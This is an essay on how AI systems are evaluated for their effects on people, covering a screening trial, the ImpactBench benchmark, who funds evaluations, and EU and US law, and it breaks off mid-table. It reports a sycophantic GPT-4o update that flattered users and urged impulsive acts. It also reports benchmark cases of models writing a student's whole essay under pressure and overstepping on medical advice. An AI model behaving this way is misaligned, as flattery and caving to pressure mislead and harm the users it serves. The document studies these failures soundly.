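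Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results in *The Lancet*. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detects, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and AI did not increase false alarms. But the trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

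If $S$ is the number of cancers found at screening and $I$ is the number of interval cancers, then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{S}{S+I}.$$

In the AI group, screening found 338 cancers and 82 more appeared before the next screening, so the sensitivity was 80.5% (338 of 420). In the other group, screening found 262 cancers and 93 more appeared before the next screening, so the sensitivity was 73.8% (262 of 355).

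Most of the rise comes from $S$. If the AI group had still found 338 cancers but had also had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, even though just as many women would have been diagnosed between screenings as in the other group.

The value of the extra detections depends on what would have happened to those women otherwise. Some had a dangerous tumour that doctors could now treat earlier. Others may have had a slow-growing one that would never have troubled them, so detecting it led to unnecessary treatment. Sensitivity counts both as successes because it measures how well radiologists find cancer with the software's help. The number of interval cancers is better evidence of whether screening spares women a later and often more serious diagnosis.

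On that question, the trial's result is compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. But the trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was appreciably worse than usual screening, and it ruled that out. Interim results had also shown that the software cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, which is a benefit even if outcomes for the women stay the same.

### The over-agreeable update

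OpenAI had evidence from users before it released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The update flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

Part of the cause was probably that OpenAI had started training the model with a reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and the company believes the new reward weakened another one that had limited sycophancy.

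Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, along with safety tests for serious misuse, and the results looked good. It also gave the new version to a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy, and the company released the model.

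Ren and colleagues had included a sycophancy benchmark in their 2024 study, and a similar test might have caught the problem quickly. The trial with users missed it because it measured whether they liked the model, and a flattering chatbot will do well on that measure. Studying people is therefore not enough if researchers measure the wrong thing.

OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for delay. The company's account describes what the model did but doesn't estimate how many people took its bad advice.

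### How ImpactBench works

In October 2026 a team led from the MIT Media Lab tried to test for sycophancy and many other such behaviours at once with the *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026). Of its 809 metrics, 460 check for desirable behaviour, such as encouraging a user to think a problem through, and 349 check for harmful behaviour, such as discouraging a user from seeing friends.

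Language models do most of the work:

1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 drafts metrics from 26 sources, which include existing benchmarks and proposals from outside experts. The team's own experts then revise them.
2. For each metric, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol writes three situations in which the behaviour might occur. Each has one version with a teenager and one with an adult, which makes six.
3. Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user and chats with the model under test for up to six turns. It has secret instructions to provoke a failure, and prompts at certain points to push harder or reveal a new fact.
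4. GPT-5.6 Luna reads the conversation and decides whether the behaviour in question occurred. The model under test passes if it showed a desirable behaviour or avoided a harmful one.

The team ran this procedure on ten models, so the number of conversations was

$$809 \times 6 \times 10 = 48{,}540.$$

In one of them, the simulated user was a university student with a deadline who wanted a thesis statement and an outline for a psychology paper. Claude Sonnet 5, which was also one of the ten models tested, first asked for the student's own ideas. When the student pressed, it wrote the whole essay and described it as "ready to paste in". It later refused to invent references, so it would have received full marks on a test that checked only for fabricated sources.

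Another simulated user couldn't decide between a secure job and a better one far from family. GPT-5.6 Terra first asked about money and career prospects. When the user got frustrated and demanded an answer, the model replied, "Turn down this offer." It then admitted that it had sounded too certain and went back to discussing both sides. Someone who read only the last message would have seen nothing wrong, which is a good reason to score whole conversations.

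| Area | Desirable behaviour shown | Harmful behaviour avoided |
|---|---|---|
| All metrics | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |
| Physical health | 72.9% | 34.9% |
| Social relationships | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |

The models' scores varied much more for avoiding harmful behaviour (29.8% to 68.4%) than for showing desirable behaviour (59.2% to 75.1%). On physical health, the models often gave useful information but then went too far, for example by making a diagnosis or recommending medicine without a doctor's involvement. These results support Archiwaranguprok and colleagues' decision to report the two kinds of score separately.

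The low scores for learning, which a school would notice first, mean that models usually did the work when a simulated student pressed them to. No real students took part, so the scores don't measure how the models affect learning.

### How far to trust the scores

Despite its name, ImpactBench measures how models behave towards simulated users, not how they affect people. It describes its metrics as proxies and states that passing a metric about autonomy doesn't show that users become more autonomous. Its public website is easier to misread. The site gives each model a "nutrition label" with a letter grade for "Overall Impact", such as a B-minus for GPT-5.6 Luna. Unlike the sugar listed on a food label, that impact has not been measured.

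The scores also don't measure how often these behaviours occur in daily life. The simulated users were trying to make the models fail, and the team's experts judged 61 of 86 sampled conversations to put significant or extreme pressure on the model. A harm-avoidance score of 53.1% therefore doesn't mean that nearly half of all chats contain something harmful. A chatbot product may also behave differently from the underlying model the team tested, because companies add instructions and safeguards.

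Whether the automated judge was right is a separate matter. The team asked 19 outside experts, in fields such as psychology and communication, to assess conversations for 18 of the 809 metrics. The judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of cases. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa as well:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect by chance. ImpactBench's kappa of 0.667 implies that chance alone would have produced agreement half the time:

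$$\frac{0.833 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} \approx 0.667$$

So the judge achieved a respectable two-thirds of the possible improvement over chance. But a majority of experts is meaningful only where several of them rated the same conversation, which happened for just four metrics, with nine conversations each. On those metrics, pairs of experts gave the same verdict between 44.4% and 73.3% of the time, and they agreed least about whether a model had given a learner the right kind of support. Where experts disagree this much, the correct verdict is unclear, so a more accurate judge wouldn't help.

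The experts also considered whether the conversations properly tested each metric. They said yes in 20 of 33 assessments, were unsure in ten, and said no in three. One group of metrics, about models that intrude on a user's planning, had a pass rate of zero for avoiding harmful behaviour across ten models. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues suspect that the scoring may be partly responsible for this result.

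They checked the judge's consistency by having it assess the same 240 conversations three times, and it gave the same verdict each time for 82.5% of them. But a consistent judge can still be biased, and this one, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models tested. It came second on both kinds of metric, behind GPT-5.6 Terra from the same company. Both may well deserve their places, but language models tend to favour their own work, so a judge that wasn't among the models tested would make the ranking more convincing.

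### Speed against evidence

Simulation's great advantage is speed. The ImpactBench team can test a new model as soon as it comes out, and add a metric without changing the rest of the procedure. The Swedish trial began enrolling women in 2021, and its full results appeared in 2026. That delay is tolerable for screening software that a hospital may use for years. Bean, Payne and colleagues needed much less time, but the chatbots they tested were already out of date when their paper appeared in a journal.

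Rare harms make human studies slower and more expensive still. If a chatbot causes a certain injury to a proportion $p$ of its users, the chance that a study of $n$ people will include no case at all is $(1-p)^n$. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, researchers need roughly

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

people. For an injury that affects 1 user in 10,000, that is 30,000 people, and one case wouldn't prove that the chatbot was the cause. Comparing two groups takes far more. Even with 106,000 women, the Swedish researchers couldn't tell whether a 12% fall in interval cancers was real.

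Some experiments would also be unethical. Researchers can't randomly assign suicidal teenagers to a chatbot they suspect of encouraging self-harm, one of the harms alleged in lawsuits against OpenAI. They can instead have a language model play the teenager and see how the chatbot replies. If the chatbot encourages self-harm, the developer has reason enough to fix it without waiting for evidence that somebody was hurt.

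This ethical argument has limits, because a company that releases an update without a study still exposes people to it, in much larger numbers and with nobody tracking what happens to them. OpenAI's users never agreed to test how an over-agreeable chatbot would affect their decisions. A small study with volunteers, careful monitoring and a rule for stopping early would have put fewer people at risk.

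Many of the effects that worry parents and employers are common enough and safe enough to study in experiments. A school could let a randomly chosen half of its classes do homework with a chatbot for a term, then give every pupil the same exam without it. This would show whether using the chatbot left pupils knowing more or less, without relying on simulated conversations.

Several researchers want to combine the methods. *CIRCLE* (2026) proposes a single process of benchmarks, red teaming and field trials, in which every metric is linked to an outcome that matters to the people concerned. It acknowledges that this adds cost and complexity. Another 2026 proposal, for "Human-AI, Context-Specific" benchmarks, would test people and AI together where they work. Schwartz and colleagues suggest shared testing centres, so that organisations don't each have to recruit volunteers and build a test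 site.

Simulation could replace more studies of real people if researchers showed that it predicts what happens to them. They could test this by randomly assigning students to several models with very different ImpactBench scores for learning and comparing the students' examination results. If students learned more with the higher-scoring models, the benchmark would be a reasonable substitute for such a trial when the next model comes out. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues themselves call the validity of their metrics the central question. In the experiment with medical chatbots, simulated patients gave little idea of how real people would fare, so simulation may not predict real outcomes, at least for some uses.

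## 2024 to 2026: who decides what is tested

Critics and defenders agree on most of the faults of benchmarks, yet developers publish less about their models' social impact than they did in 2022. One reason is that developers, rather than critics, choose most of the tests, and the investors, buyers and lawmakers who rely on the results have mostly asked what a model can do.

### Who runs the tests

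When a company releases a leading model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model and the tests the company relied on. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, published in 2026, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and some received money from developers whose models they helped assess. Most of the funding came from a small set of philanthropies, companies and governments.

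These figures cover only what evaluators and funders disclose. They also show who ran the tests but not what the tests were for, which can't be inferred from who ran them because a developer can study harm and an outsider can test mathematics.

But the best-known outside evaluators have narrow specialities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the sector as very young, with all its main organisations in the United States and the United Kingdom. Apollo Research mostly tests for deception, SecureBio assesses biological risks, and Transluce favours methods that look inside a model. Deception and biological weapons are among the severe risks that Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test for. None of the three organisations specialises in how AI affects ordinary users.

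Developers also set the terms on which outsiders work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies have limited what evaluators can see and given them very little time. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their laboratories with "employee-like" privileges, but disagreements soon arose over what the evaluators could publish. Kalkar and colleagues also warn that evaluators and company staff often move in the same circles and have similar ideas about which risks matter. If so, evaluators with a different source of funding might still ask the same questions. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have an interest in seeing more independent evaluation.

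### The FrontierMath dispute

Branford and Kraft recount a dispute over FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create it, and the two agreed to keep their partnership secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. OpenAI then used o3's FrontierMath score to advertise the model. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train o3 on the problems.

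The secrecy was a serious fault, because people who read about the score couldn't take the arrangement into account. But Branford and Kraft go too far when they write that such behaviour invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation, since they give no evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. On its *Support Us* page, Epoch AI now commits to disclosing research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry.

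But disclosing a sponsor doesn't change what the sponsor pays for. OpenAI paid for hard mathematics problems, so the field got a better test of mathematics. A study of how chatbots affect pupils would also have needed a sponsor.

### The case for testing by developers

Developers have good reasons to run most tests themselves. They can examine a model throughout its training, check what data went into it, and test it again after each change, while outsiders often see only a nearly finished version. A test can also miss a dangerous ability if it doesn't draw out the model's best performance, and developers employ many of the people who know how to do that with a new model.

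They can also act quickly on the results. In *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), a scientist who works on safety benchmarks said that falling scores had sometimes led colleagues to discover a mistake and work late to replace a version of the model before release, which would not be possible with an outside report that arrived a month later.

Confidentiality is another obstacle for outside evaluators. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that a company doesn't want to hand over its model because a rival could copy it. But if evaluators send secret test questions to the company's computers, the company could train its next model on them. The paper finds that current methods do particularly little to protect the evaluators.

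The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, presents outside assessment as a complement to internal work. This division of labour is sensible for tests of capability, provided that outsiders can check the important results. It works less well for effects on people, because a developer that knows its model well still knows less about a school's pupils than the school does. Kalkar and colleagues note that information about what happens when people use a system lies with the organisations that deploy it, and that often nobody collects it.

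Access, speed and expertise also do not ensure that a company looks for the right thing. OpenAI had all three when it released the over-agreeable version of GPT-4o.

Some reformers would have developers pay for outside tests without choosing the tester. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that companies pay into a common fund. Kalkar and colleagues would also let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company couldn't improve its result by withholding information.

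### What practitioners do with scores

In September 2024, Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States about how they used benchmarks. The group included academics, engineers, policy staff and a nurse. All of them used scores to compare models, for example to see whether a new version was better than the last. But people who worked on products or policy rarely considered a good score enough for an important decision.

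Low scores had more influence than high ones. One research engineer said that a very bad result could be a "hammer blow" that ended a project. But a software developer had "never seen someone launch or not launch" because of a benchmark. Another interviewee got nervous when colleagues called a model ready for release because of a benchmark result, which suggests that benchmarks did influence some people's judgment.

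A senior engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for following one person from week to week but of little use for judging which of two people is healthier. Interviewees were happiest with benchmarks that closely matched the job. A speech-recognition developer relied on the word error rate, the measure that DARPA's contests had used in the 1980s, because the system's purpose was to transcribe words correctly. A student working on medical AI had found that multiple-choice scores did not reflect how models performed in the clinic.

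The interviews help explain why public benchmarks change slowly. Researchers need existing benchmarks to show whether a new method beats an old one. One interviewee said that a paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. People with other needs often build private tests instead. The scientist who worked on safety benchmarks, for instance, tested models against the company's own policy, so the tests were of little use to anyone else. Dissatisfied practitioners can therefore solve their own problem without improving the public benchmarks.

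The study can't show how common each practice is, because the sample was small, all but three of the interviewees identified as men, and some were recommended by other interviewees. But it does show that practitioners know about the gap. A doctoral student thought the most valuable missing benchmarks would measure how models interact with people, but added that "there's not really a clear setup" for them. Interviewees also said that having people judge a model's output was expensive, and the judges were mostly the developers themselves.

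High scores also bring money and attention. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists benchmark scores, sales, publicity and past incidents among the things that investors and other funders consider. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on the ARC-AGI benchmark. A company that spent the same amount studying its users might get unfavorable results and no score for a leaderboard.

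### What European law requires

Governments could change these incentives by requiring different evidence. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets separate rules for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, and for general-purpose models, like those behind chatbots.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metric was used. The European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks. Article 15 doesn't say what the system should be accurate at, so a company selling CV-screening software might report only how often the software agrees with recruiters. Other parts of the Act require providers to look for bias that could lead to discrimination.

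The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* contains the Act's closest equivalent to a duty to study effects on people. Before using most kinds of high-risk system, a public body or a private company that provides public services must assess how this could affect people's fundamental rights. So must organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They have to describe:

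- how they will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those people
- how humans will oversee it
- what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

Organisations covered by Article 27 must send the results of their assessment to a regulator and update it if circumstances change. They have to predict harm but not measure it, so a public agency could comply by filling in a questionnaire carefully, without checking what happened to anyone affected. Private employers that use AI to screen CVs usually don't have to do the assessment.

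Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The stated reason is delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

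### How Europe classifies general-purpose models

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators assess with tools that include benchmarks. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model using the criteria in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* lists, beginning with the model's size, training data and computing power. The explanatory text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* adds that thresholds may take account of how many people a model could affect, though this measures the model's reach and not its effects on those people.

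*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report for the Commission, proposes combining scores from existing benchmarks into one measure of general ability. Ren and colleagues used the same method for their capability score. This is a defensible way to decide which companies to regulate, because regulators need a rule they can apply before anyone has been hurt, and more capable models can do more damage. But the combined score does not measure how much damage a model does.

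Developers of these models must then assess and reduce the risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, not to AI systems built on them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the EU's clearest account so far of how it expects developers to test their models. Developers must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to health and fundamental rights.

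According to the reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the methods include benchmarks, red teaming and human uplift studies, and companies generally have to involve independent outside evaluators. An uplift study compares people who have a model with people who don't. The experiment on medical advice had the same design, but these uplift studies usually measure how much the model helps someone do something dangerous.

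These duties already apply. ComplexDiscovery reports that the amendments did not delay the full enforcement role of the EU's AI Office, which began on 2 August 2026. The EU therefore already enforces tests of what the most capable models could do, but public bodies need not assess how AI might affect the people they serve until at least December 2027.

### What American law requires

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. "The Many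 Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System", published by Lawfare in October 2026, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

Very little is public about the tests. In November, The Information reported that officials would not give details ("Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework"). Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the government is testing for the right dangers, or whether it considers effects on users at all. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed test for help with biological weapons could help someone build one, but that doesn't justify keeping the list of subjects secret.

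Several states have passed their own laws, which Kalkar and colleagues summarise. Some of these laws rely on independent verification organisations, outside bodies that a government approves to check AI systems.

| Rule | What someone must assess | Who assesses it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Provider of a high-risk system | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
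| EU, Article 27 | Risks to the rights of people affected | Mostly public bodies that use a high-risk system | From December 2027 |
| EU, Article 51 | Capabilities of general-purpose models | Developers and the Commission | Applies now |
| US executive order | Not public | Federal government | Voluntary on paper |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Catastrophic risks | Outside auditors, every year | From 2028 |
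| Connecticut, HB 5222 | Risks and harms that the state specifies | Up to five approved organisations | Voluntary pilot |
| California, SB 813 | No compulsory assessment | Organisations that the state approves | Approval required by 2028 |

Connecticut's pilot leaves the most room to test for everyday harms, because it covers AI systems in use and lets the state decide which harms count. A company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases, which makes a poor choice of test more serious. If approved evaluators measure only accuracy, a company could cite a good result when someone sues over an injury that the test didn't cover.

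Kalkar and colleagues complain that most American proposals concentrate on catastrophe. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let the government act only against an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain causes, such as a biological weapon. One argument for this priority is that courts can compensate someone harmed by a chatbot but can't undo a pandemic. But this priority means that people with everyday injuries have to rely on the courts, usually after the harm has happened.

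### Harm in court

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. Tech Policy Press described the cases that month in "Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI". The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. It also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

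None of these allegations has been established. But the suits concern what happened to particular people, which a benchmark can't measure. Lawyers can also demand internal documents, including records of what a company tested and knew, that outside evaluators could obtain only with the company's consent.

Lawsuits are a poor way to find out how common a harm is. If a chatbot has a billion users and seriously injures one in ten million, 100 people are injured, enough for many terrible cases despite the very low rate. A harm that is slight for each person may never reach a court, even if it affects millions. Courts must also decide whether the chatbot caused an injury that might have happened anyway, and the records of one conversation may not be enough to show this. If the parties settle, the public may never learn the answer.

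Lawsuits can still change what companies measure. OpenAI began testing for sycophancy after a public failure, and the risk of paying damages gives every developer a reason to test for harms that have led to legal claims. But that risk also gives developers a reason not to study those harms too thoroughly, because findings of harm could become evidence against the company that paid for the study.

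### Benchmarking as an injustice

Branford and Kraft consider the concentration of control over benchmarks unjust. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that ordinary social processes can oppress people even when nobody intends it. They find four of her five "faces of oppression" in benchmarking:

- Exploitation: many researchers work to raise the same scores, and large companies turn the improvements into products and prestige.
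- Marginalisation: researchers without much computing power can't compete, and work on less common languages gets little recognition because most popular benchmarks test only English.
- Powerlessness: most researchers have no say in the rules they compete under, and the public has to take the scores on trust.
- Cultural imperialism: a dominant group's standards pass for neutral ones. For example, many researchers measure toxicity with Perspective API, a program with known biases.

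They call the injustice "structural" because it results largely from many people doing normal and often well-intentioned work. Following the philosopher Maeve McKeown, they also call it "avoidable", since powerful companies could change the system but don't. They want evaluations that are local, regular and open to challenge by the people affected, and they want regulators to provide the means.

There is good evidence that control over what is tested is concentrated. A few funders support most outside evaluation, and Koch and colleagues found a similar concentration among the institutions that make datasets. It is harder to show that benchmarks cause the resulting disadvantages. Branford and Kraft argue that companies won't pay for data in less common languages if it doesn't raise their scores. That is plausible, but companies might neglect those languages anyway because they have less text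 to train on or fewer paying customers. One could test the argument by checking whether models improve faster in a language after a prominent benchmark includes it.

The field's history also complicates their account, because benchmarks gave outsiders a way to prove themselves, as in DARPA's speech contests. That route is less useful now that competing can cost millions. Evaluations with local communities would cost more than benchmarks, so without public money, whoever can pay for them could end up controlling them too.

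The charge that the injustice is avoidable is most convincing for disclosure, because companies could resume the energy reporting they have cut back. It is less convincing where nobody yet has a good measure, as with many effects on society.

### Whether the abilities are real

Branford and Kraft also argue that people should be sceptical when companies say their models reason or know things almost as humans do. They point out that the companies profit from such statements, and argue that many prominent benchmarks do little except mislead the public and make AI seem too hard for ordinary people to understand. The companies' financial interest is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't show that the claims are false.

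Mathematics provides a check that doesn't depend on benchmark scores. In October 2026, two months after Branford and Kraft's paper, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. The release included a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Scott Aaronson reports in "The Mathocalypse" that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. The model can't have memorised the proof, because nobody had proved the conjecture before.

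The proof is strong evidence that leading models can reason about mathematics at the level of the best human experts, and that their high scores in mathematics are not mostly marketing. It doesn't validate every benchmark, and a model that proves theorems may still give a patient bad advice.

Branford and Kraft's argument about power doesn't depend on whether the FrontierMath scores are accurate. Either way, a company that sells AI paid for the test and helped decide that mathematics was worth measuring.

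## What an evaluation aimed at harms would need

Even an evaluator with plenty of money, full access and nothing to sell would have to work out how to measure harm. Safety engineers, epidemiologists and accident investigators have methods for parts of the job. Together they suggest nine requirements:

1. Name the harm and the people who may suffer it.
2. Define it so that someone can count it.
3. Estimate exposure, meaning how many people the system reaches and how often.
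4. Test the system with its users.
5. Compare the result with what people would do without the system.
6. Report results separately for each group.
7. Monitor the system after release.
8. Set in advance the result that will trigger action.
9. Give someone independent the access to check.

An invented example shows how these fit together. A pharmacy chain is choosing between two chatbots to answer customers' questions about their medicines. Chatbot A gets 4% of the important questions wrong and chatbot B gets 6% wrong, so a leaderboard would rank A first.

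### Naming the harm and the people at risk

A wrong answer is a hazard, a condition that can lead to a later harm, such as a customer taking two medicines that are dangerous together. Developers tend to think of hazards first. *Farsight* (2024) describes a tool that suggests possible harms to people designing AI applications. Before using it, most participants in its study looked for harms by asking how the AI could fail. Afterwards they thought more about people who might suffer indirectly, such as an elderly man whose daughter asks the pharmacy's chatbot questions for him.

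Safety engineers have a method that starts with what people could lose. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, explain the four steps of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use mainly for safety-critical systems such as aircraft. For the pharmacy, the steps might go like this:

1. Analysts list everyone with a stake in the chatbot, what each could lose, and the hazards behind each loss. They turn each hazard into a rule, such as "never approve a dangerous combination".
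2. They map who or what enforces each rule. A pharmacist might review every answer about blood thinners.
3. They ask how each safeguard could go wrong. It could be missing, incorrect, mistimed or out of order, or it could go on too long or stop too soon. The pharmacist might review an answer an hour after the customer has read it.
4. They look for the reasons, such as too few pharmacists on a Sunday, and change the safeguards.

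Hong and colleagues tried the method on a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. With help from OpenAI's GPT-4o, they listed 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. One was that the chatbot might recommend a trail in hazardous conditions. STPA's main weakness is that it takes experts a long time, and the language model analysed all the losses in a few minutes for under $2. But someone still has to decide which hazards matter most. The researchers chose three to work on, none of which would get a hiker killed: poor personalisation, the lack of a monitoring dashboard, and the lack of a way for users to withdraw consent. They were only illustrating the method, but a busy team could make the same choice in a real evaluation. Past accidents can help set priorities, and *RiskLens* (2026) ranks recorded AI incidents by their relevance to a planned product.

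The people at risk should help draw up the list, but organisations often let others speak for them. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began to use software that scores families when someone reports suspected child maltreatment. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examined official documents in which the county calls community engagement a priority. In practice, service providers stood in for the community, and the documents do not include concerns that families had raised with researchers, even as suggestions the county rejected.

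It also matters when people are consulted. *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints* (2026) asked residents of Los Angeles County about a planned wildfire-risk tool while it existed only as sketches and sample outputs. Their objections could still change the design, but nobody could say how they would use a tool that didn't exist yet. Developers can also forget what participants told them, so *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes turning each concern into a test that developers rerun on every new version.

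### A definition that someone can count

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for defining a harm in terms of how many people in a certain group, who do a certain thing, suffer a stated event in a given period. The pharmacy could count how many of the customers who ask the chatbot about combining medicines go on each year to take a combination listed as dangerous in the national medicines guide.

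For harms without such a guide, the four levels that Wallach and colleagues set out, from a disputed concept to a number, are more useful. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) used them in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* to decide when a picture of an object is culturally appropriate. In hour-long online workshops, blind and partially sighted people in Britain discussed how an image generator should show a guide cane and a braille notetaker. Residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu did the same for objects such as a festival boat and a drum. The researchers turned the answers into scoring rules and explored whether a language model could apply them. They treated the participants as experts on their own experience, not as representatives of everyone in their community, so another workshop might produce different rules.

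The main weakness of any countable definition is that it leaves out some harms. The pharmacy's definition leaves out customers who get too worried to take medicine they need. Evaluators may also be tempted to count hazards in the chatbot's output as harms. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Measuring What Matters*, examined 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 papers. They found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one part of a system, such as the model, to a harm that users experienced.

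### Exposure

The pharmacy can count queries in the chatbot's logs. Most will be harmless ones about opening hours, so it should count only consequential queries, where a wrong answer could lead to a dangerous combination of drugs. Suppose there are 100,000 of these a year.

Logs are less useful for studying a whole population. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) compare relying on logs to studying smoking with data only on people who buy cigarettes. They distinguish personal exposure, which comes from choosing to use AI, from ambient exposure, which also reaches people who have never opened a chatbot. For instance, hospital software may determine how long such a person waits in the emergency department.

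Surveys can cover the whole population. In one survey of 1,163 American adults, 17% used AI for health purposes, including 30% of Black adults, 16% of white adults and 9% of Hispanic adults. Any benefits or harms would therefore fall unevenly. But people misjudge how much they use technology, and results for small groups are uncertain. Parikh and colleagues also found no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health outcomes.

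### What users do with a wrong answer

Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"*, recommend studying how people use a system in their work and running shadow studies, in which evaluators see a system's output but nobody acts on it. A shadow study could safely show the pharmacy how often each chatbot answers real questions incorrectly, but not how many customers would act on the mistakes.

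For that, the pharmacy needs a human-outcome study, perhaps with volunteers who play patients, as in the experiment on medical advice. It should look separately at what they do after wrong answers, because people who accept 90% of all answers may still reject most of the wrong ones if the mistakes are obvious. At B's error rate, volunteers would have to ask about 1,700 questions to receive 100 wrong answers, so the researchers might have to plant some. The main weakness, as in that experiment, is that the volunteers aren't real patients.

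### What people would do without it

Customers without a chatbot still take medicines, and some make mistakes after asking a pharmacist, searching the web or guessing. To find out how many, the researchers could add a control group without a chatbot, as the experiment on medical advice did.

A comparison of this kind is possible even when nobody knows the right answer. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) considers software that helps officials judge bids for a contract. It measures how often a person and an AI system disagree, and compares that with how often two people disagree. In 200 invented cases, the rate of inconsistency was 0.2 percentage points lower with AI. That difference is less than one case, so it is no evidence of an improvement. Even a larger difference would not show that the decisions were fair, because two judges who agree can both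 be unfair.

Someone has to choose the baseline, and that choice can bias the comparison. For example, almost any chatbot can look good compared with the service at a pharmacy that has just cut its pharmacists' hours.

### Adding it up

The pharmacy can now estimate the expected number of harms:

$$H = \sum_g n_g \times p_g \times r_g \times s_g$$

For each group of users $g$, $n$ is the number of consequential queries, $p$ is the share of those queries that the assistant answers wrongly, $r$ is the share of users who act on the error, and $s$ is the severity of the result. Here $s$ is 1 for every dangerous combination. Suppose assistant A sounds certain about everything, while assistant B shows the guide's own entry beside each answer, so far more of B's users notice a mistake.

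| Option | Queries | Wrong answers | Users who act on the error | Harms |
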